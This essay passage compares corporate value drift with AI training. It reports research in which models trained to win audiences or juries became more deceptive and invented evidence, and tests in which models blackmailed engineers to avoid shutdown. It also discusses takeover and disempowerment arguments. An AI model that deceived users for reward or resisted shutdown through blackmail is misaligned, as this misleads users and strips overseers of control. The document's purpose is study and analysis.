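Suppose the filter-maker wants people to have safe water, and its AI sales assistant actually follows a specification telling it to be honest. The market then starts to reward untested filters, and further training rewards the assistant for sales. Kokotajlo lists several things that can happen to a system in this position. The table applies them to the company and its assistant.

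| What happens | The filter-maker | The sales assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The principle changes | The board rewrites the mission, or privately drops it and keeps the text for publicity | "Make the sale" replaces "be honest" as what guides its answers |
| The words stay but their meaning changes | "Safe" comes to mean "legal" | "Honest" comes to mean "not literally false" |
| Other habits stop the principle from coming up | The company hires hundreds of marketing and legal staff who never discuss safety | It stops looking up test records before it answers |
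| The principle applies only in obvious cases | The company recalls filters that make people ill but ignores doubtful test results | It admits a defect if asked directly, but otherwise says whatever sells |
| Beliefs change | The directors conclude that cheap untested filters save more lives | It comes to accept false claims about the filters |
| The principle survives | The charter protects the testing budget, so managers cut other costs | Training improves its sales technique but never finds a way to make it lie |

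Kokotajlo's example of changing beliefs is an employee at an AI company who at first thinks developers should slow down as AI becomes dangerous, but decides under competitive pressure that speeding up is safer. A model's beliefs could change in a similar way. If it is supposed to serve humanity and concludes that its developer should slow down, it will spend time on this instead of its tasks. The developer would probably treat the conclusion as a bug, and further training would favour a more convenient one.

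The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Reminding the assistant to be honest might work if it has merely stopped considering honesty, but is pointless if it already counts misleading statements as honest.

The principle may survive because training is an imperfect search and can miss a version of the model that would score higher. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training does not produce models that fully satisfy their stated objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search stops short of the best solution. But these limits could equally prevent a model from becoming fully honest.

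Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in such a model. Their estimates for the pursuit of reward itself were 50, 5 and 20 per cent. Their estimates that the model would pursue different goals in different circumstances were much closer, at 80, 90 and 80 per cent. These are guesses about a hypothetical system, and Kokotajlo says all three of them are extremely uncertain.

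### Where training differs from a market

A company's profit shows how well it did but not which of its practices were responsible. Suppose a new sales script raises the filter-maker's profit by £200,000 a year, but profit also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of £200,000. About one time in four, profit will still be lower in the year after the change than in the year before, and a manager who looks only at profit would conclude that the script had failed.

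Training software instead calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, and adjusts all the weights together:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

Reinforcement learning is cruder than this formula suggests, because it usually gives a whole attempt one score. If an assistant wins a customer with nine true statements and one lie, all ten get credit. But training can repeat the process many thousands of times, whereas a company gets one set of annual results. Training can also change any part of the model. A tester who cares about safe water may keep caring whatever the company pays her for, but a model's honesty depends on the same weights that training adjusts.

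An AI model can also be copied exactly, with the same weights. By contrast, if each company that imitates a successful rival reproduces 90 per cent of its practices, only about 35 per cent of the original practices remain after ten rounds of imitation. Selection should therefore work better on models than on companies, because successful traits don't get lost in copying.

Selection takes many generations if the advantage is small. Suppose careful and careless models start with equal shares of the market, and the ratio of careless to careful use rises by 5 per cent each generation. The careful models still have 38 per cent of the market after ten generations, and take fifty to fall to 8 per cent. Training can change a single model much sooner. A developer can also restore an exact copy of an earlier version if training goes wrong, whereas the filter-maker cannot bring back its founders.

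Developers can inspect and retrain a model. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, test its honesty after every stage of training, and test whether it will break the rules for a reward. No investigator can rerun a company's history like this. But these tests help only if developers look for problems and act on what they find, and developers are also companies under competitive pressure. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the developer is racing its rivals and continues as long as there is no conclusive evidence that its model is misaligned.

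### What companies cannot do

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes further differences between companies and AI far more capable than any person. A company does better than an individual when many people can work on a problem at once. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have played Go little better than its strongest player. A company also thinks no faster than its staff and cannot redesign their brains. A superintelligent AI might think faster than people and redesign its own mind, and its copies might cooperate perfectly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not cooperate perfectly, since they sometimes came into conflict.

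The people in a company also limit what it will do to achieve its goals. Directors and employees would probably refuse to carry out a plan that killed them. An executive who has a rival murdered risks prison, while much of the benefit goes to the company. Other companies and governments, which are about as intelligent as the company, constrain it too. A superintelligent AI might not have any of these limits.

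Most of these differences concern what a system can do with its goals, not how it acquires them, so Kokotajlo's comparison could still be right about how training changes a model's goals. But companies that abandon their principles do limited damage, partly because people run them. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the argument that superintelligent AI is no more dangerous than a corporation. He also considers it a distraction to call corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely.

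### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win customers, votes and attention. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and an audience of twenty people, simulated by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the pitches on the winning pitch and the reasoning behind it. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

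Another AI model then checked new messages for misconduct. The table gives some results for the second version. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Model and task | Win rate | Misconduct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
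| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misconduct increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of misconduct, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. The gains in persuasiveness with simulated people extended to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

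Some of the effects are smaller than they sound. El and Zou report a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, which amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Their summary pairs that rise with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training runs. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misconduct increased in only 13 of the 20 combinations.

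The audience also saw only the messages, so it could no more check them than the filter-maker's customers can check its tests. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to punish false claims. The competing pitches in training all came from the same model, so a monopolist that trained its assistant on customers' choices might get the same result. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model learns from an audience's approval, but not whether more competitors make the effect worse.

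Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, varied how hard the audience was to persuade. Their models acted as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court, with a fixed list of evidence, and earned reward for making an AI juror more confident that the defendant was guilty. Some jurors started out neutral and others thought guilt unlikely. The smaller of the two main models used false information in 73 per cent of cases after training with neutral jurors and in nearly all cases after training with sceptical ones. With sceptical jurors, the number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

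Some of these inventions may not have been deliberate lies. As training progressed, the models became worse at recognising that the same claims were false, which resembles the change of beliefs on Kokotajlo's list. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with success, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. Combining guidance about acceptable methods, honest examples and penalties for misconduct gave the best compromise between persuasiveness and honesty. Teaching the models to spot inventions was not reliable on its own. A developer can therefore do for a model roughly what a regulator does for an industry, if it can detect the misconduct it wants to penalise.

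### Do models keep their earlier values?

Training may not change a value that the reward doesn't depend on. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the positions models took during training and found that the example answers used early in post-training largely set a model's values. These values mostly survived when developers went on to train the model on which of two answers people preferred. In widely used collections of such comparisons, the preferred and rejected answers express similar values, so they do little to push the model either way. When the researchers created pairs of answers with very different values, training on them could override the earlier values. Competition similarly puts little pressure on a company's purpose if that purpose costs nothing.

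Developers may also be able to make good behaviour harder to undo. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI that replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. When this model was instructed to give bad medical advice, its average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336. The score of a model with the same amount of ordinary training fell from 0.395 to 0.144.

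They then trained a model with the beneficial traits to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a model that had not yet had any of this reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell. A smaller fall is better.

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall with beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
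| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The beneficial training hardly protected the model's health advice, which the harmful training targeted directly, but it did much more to stop the damage from spreading to other behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that the two models differed in more than the beneficial traits. Any large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change. One short course of harmful training is also a weak substitute for years of market competition in which every new version has to sell.

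Misconduct may also come from pretraining rather than mistaken rewards. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from fictional tests in which AI models, including Anthropic's, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's summary of the paper attributes this largely to pretraining, which later training had failed to correct. The corporate equivalent would be staff who brought bad habits from previous jobs, rather than staff corrupted by the company's bonuses. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, training the model on documents that explained the reasons for good conduct worked better than demonstrations alone, and some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning.

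### Does competition favour systems that neglect people?

Even if one developer can protect its model's values, its rivals may not try. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will spread AI systems that put their own propagation ahead of human interests. Natural selection requires variation, a way to pass traits on, and traits that affect success. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three. He expects that companies and armies that hand over more decisions to AI, with fewer restrictions, will tend to beat more cautious ones, and that others will copy the systems that win.

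Hendrycks's argument assumes that neglecting people remains an advantage after customers, courts and governments have reacted. If a careless assistant costs its owner more in lawsuits than it brings in sales, selection favours careful ones. He accepts that people can change the outcome by choosing the motives they give AI systems, limiting what those systems may do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

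Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a different case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. If AI can replace people in these roles, neglecting people will do institutions little harm. The argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Suppose the filter-maker replaces all its staff with AI. Nobody at the factory can then accept lower pay to do careful work, resign in protest or tell a newspaper about the missing tests. Similarly, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens satisfied.

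This depends on how much institutions serve people because they need people, and how much because of laws, votes and ownership. People who no longer work could still own shares and elect governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect these protections to weaken too, since whoever gains wealth from AI can use that wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Their argument is therefore strongest if people lose economic importance before they secure legal rights that do not depend on it.

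### Copying the winner's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that competition favours any particular values. Suppose people, aided by AI that serves them, control 99 per cent of the world's resources, and AI with other goals controls the rest. If that AI finds a good way to gain influence, such as investing in factories, people can do the same. They should then keep roughly 99 per cent of the influence over the long-term future.

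The argument assumes that AI that serves people can carry out the same strategies about as well as AI that doesn't, and that people can copy those strategies in time. Christiano discusses ways this could fail, including that aligning an AI system may be harder than making it powerful. The argument also requires people to be willing to put off enjoying their resources if their rivals do, as an owner does when she reinvests all her profits.

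This argument can protect an organisation's goals but not its principles, as Kokotajlo distinguishes them. Goals concern outcomes, and principles concern how one acts. If the filter-maker wants as many people as possible to have safe water fifty years from now, it can skip the tests, grow as fast as its rivals and spend its fortune on clean water later. If its principle is never to sell an untested filter, it cannot copy its rivals without breaking that principle. Likewise, an AI assistant with a principle against lying cannot copy rivals that win customers by lying. Even for the company with the long-term goal, the plan works only if it still wants safe water after fifty years of behaving like a company that doesn't.

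### When misaligned AIs compete for a user

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition between misaligned AIs can help a user if some weighted average of the AIs' goals is close to the user's own goal, apart from a constant. This holds even if no single AI shares the user's goal.

In one example, a doctor consults AIs that drug companies have built. Each AI's goals are the patient's health and having the doctor prescribe its own company's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, and each AI adds 4 points for its own.

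| | Benefit to the patient | Value to company A's AI | Value to company B's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Drug B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The average is always 2 points more than the benefit to the patient, so the condition holds. If the doctor is about to prescribe drug A by mistake, company B's AI gains 6 points by telling her the truth, and company A's AI loses only 2. In general, when better information helps the user, the average value to the AIs rises too, so at least one of them gains by providing it. Collina and colleagues prove that the user then does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI, as long as such an AI could have led her to the best decision. They prove a similar result for a user who tests every AI and uses only the best.

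Collina and colleagues also found some evidence that the condition is realistic. They asked AI models to judge ethical scenarios using up to 100 rephrased versions of one prompt, and a weighted combination of the answers matched the original judgements much better than any single version did. Combinations of different models' answers matched people's survey answers better than individual models' answers did.

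But users must know how each AI tends to behave, or be able to test how well it serves them. El and Zou's simulated customers could do neither. Competition also helps less when the AIs share an interest that conflicts with the user's. Suppose taking no drug is best for the patient, at 9 points, and both companies also earn a fee worth 2 points whenever the doctor prescribes a drug. Company A's AI now values drug B at 10 and company B's AI values it at 14, while both value taking no drug at 9. The doctor could then get honest advice about which drug to prescribe, but no warning that the patient doesn't need one.
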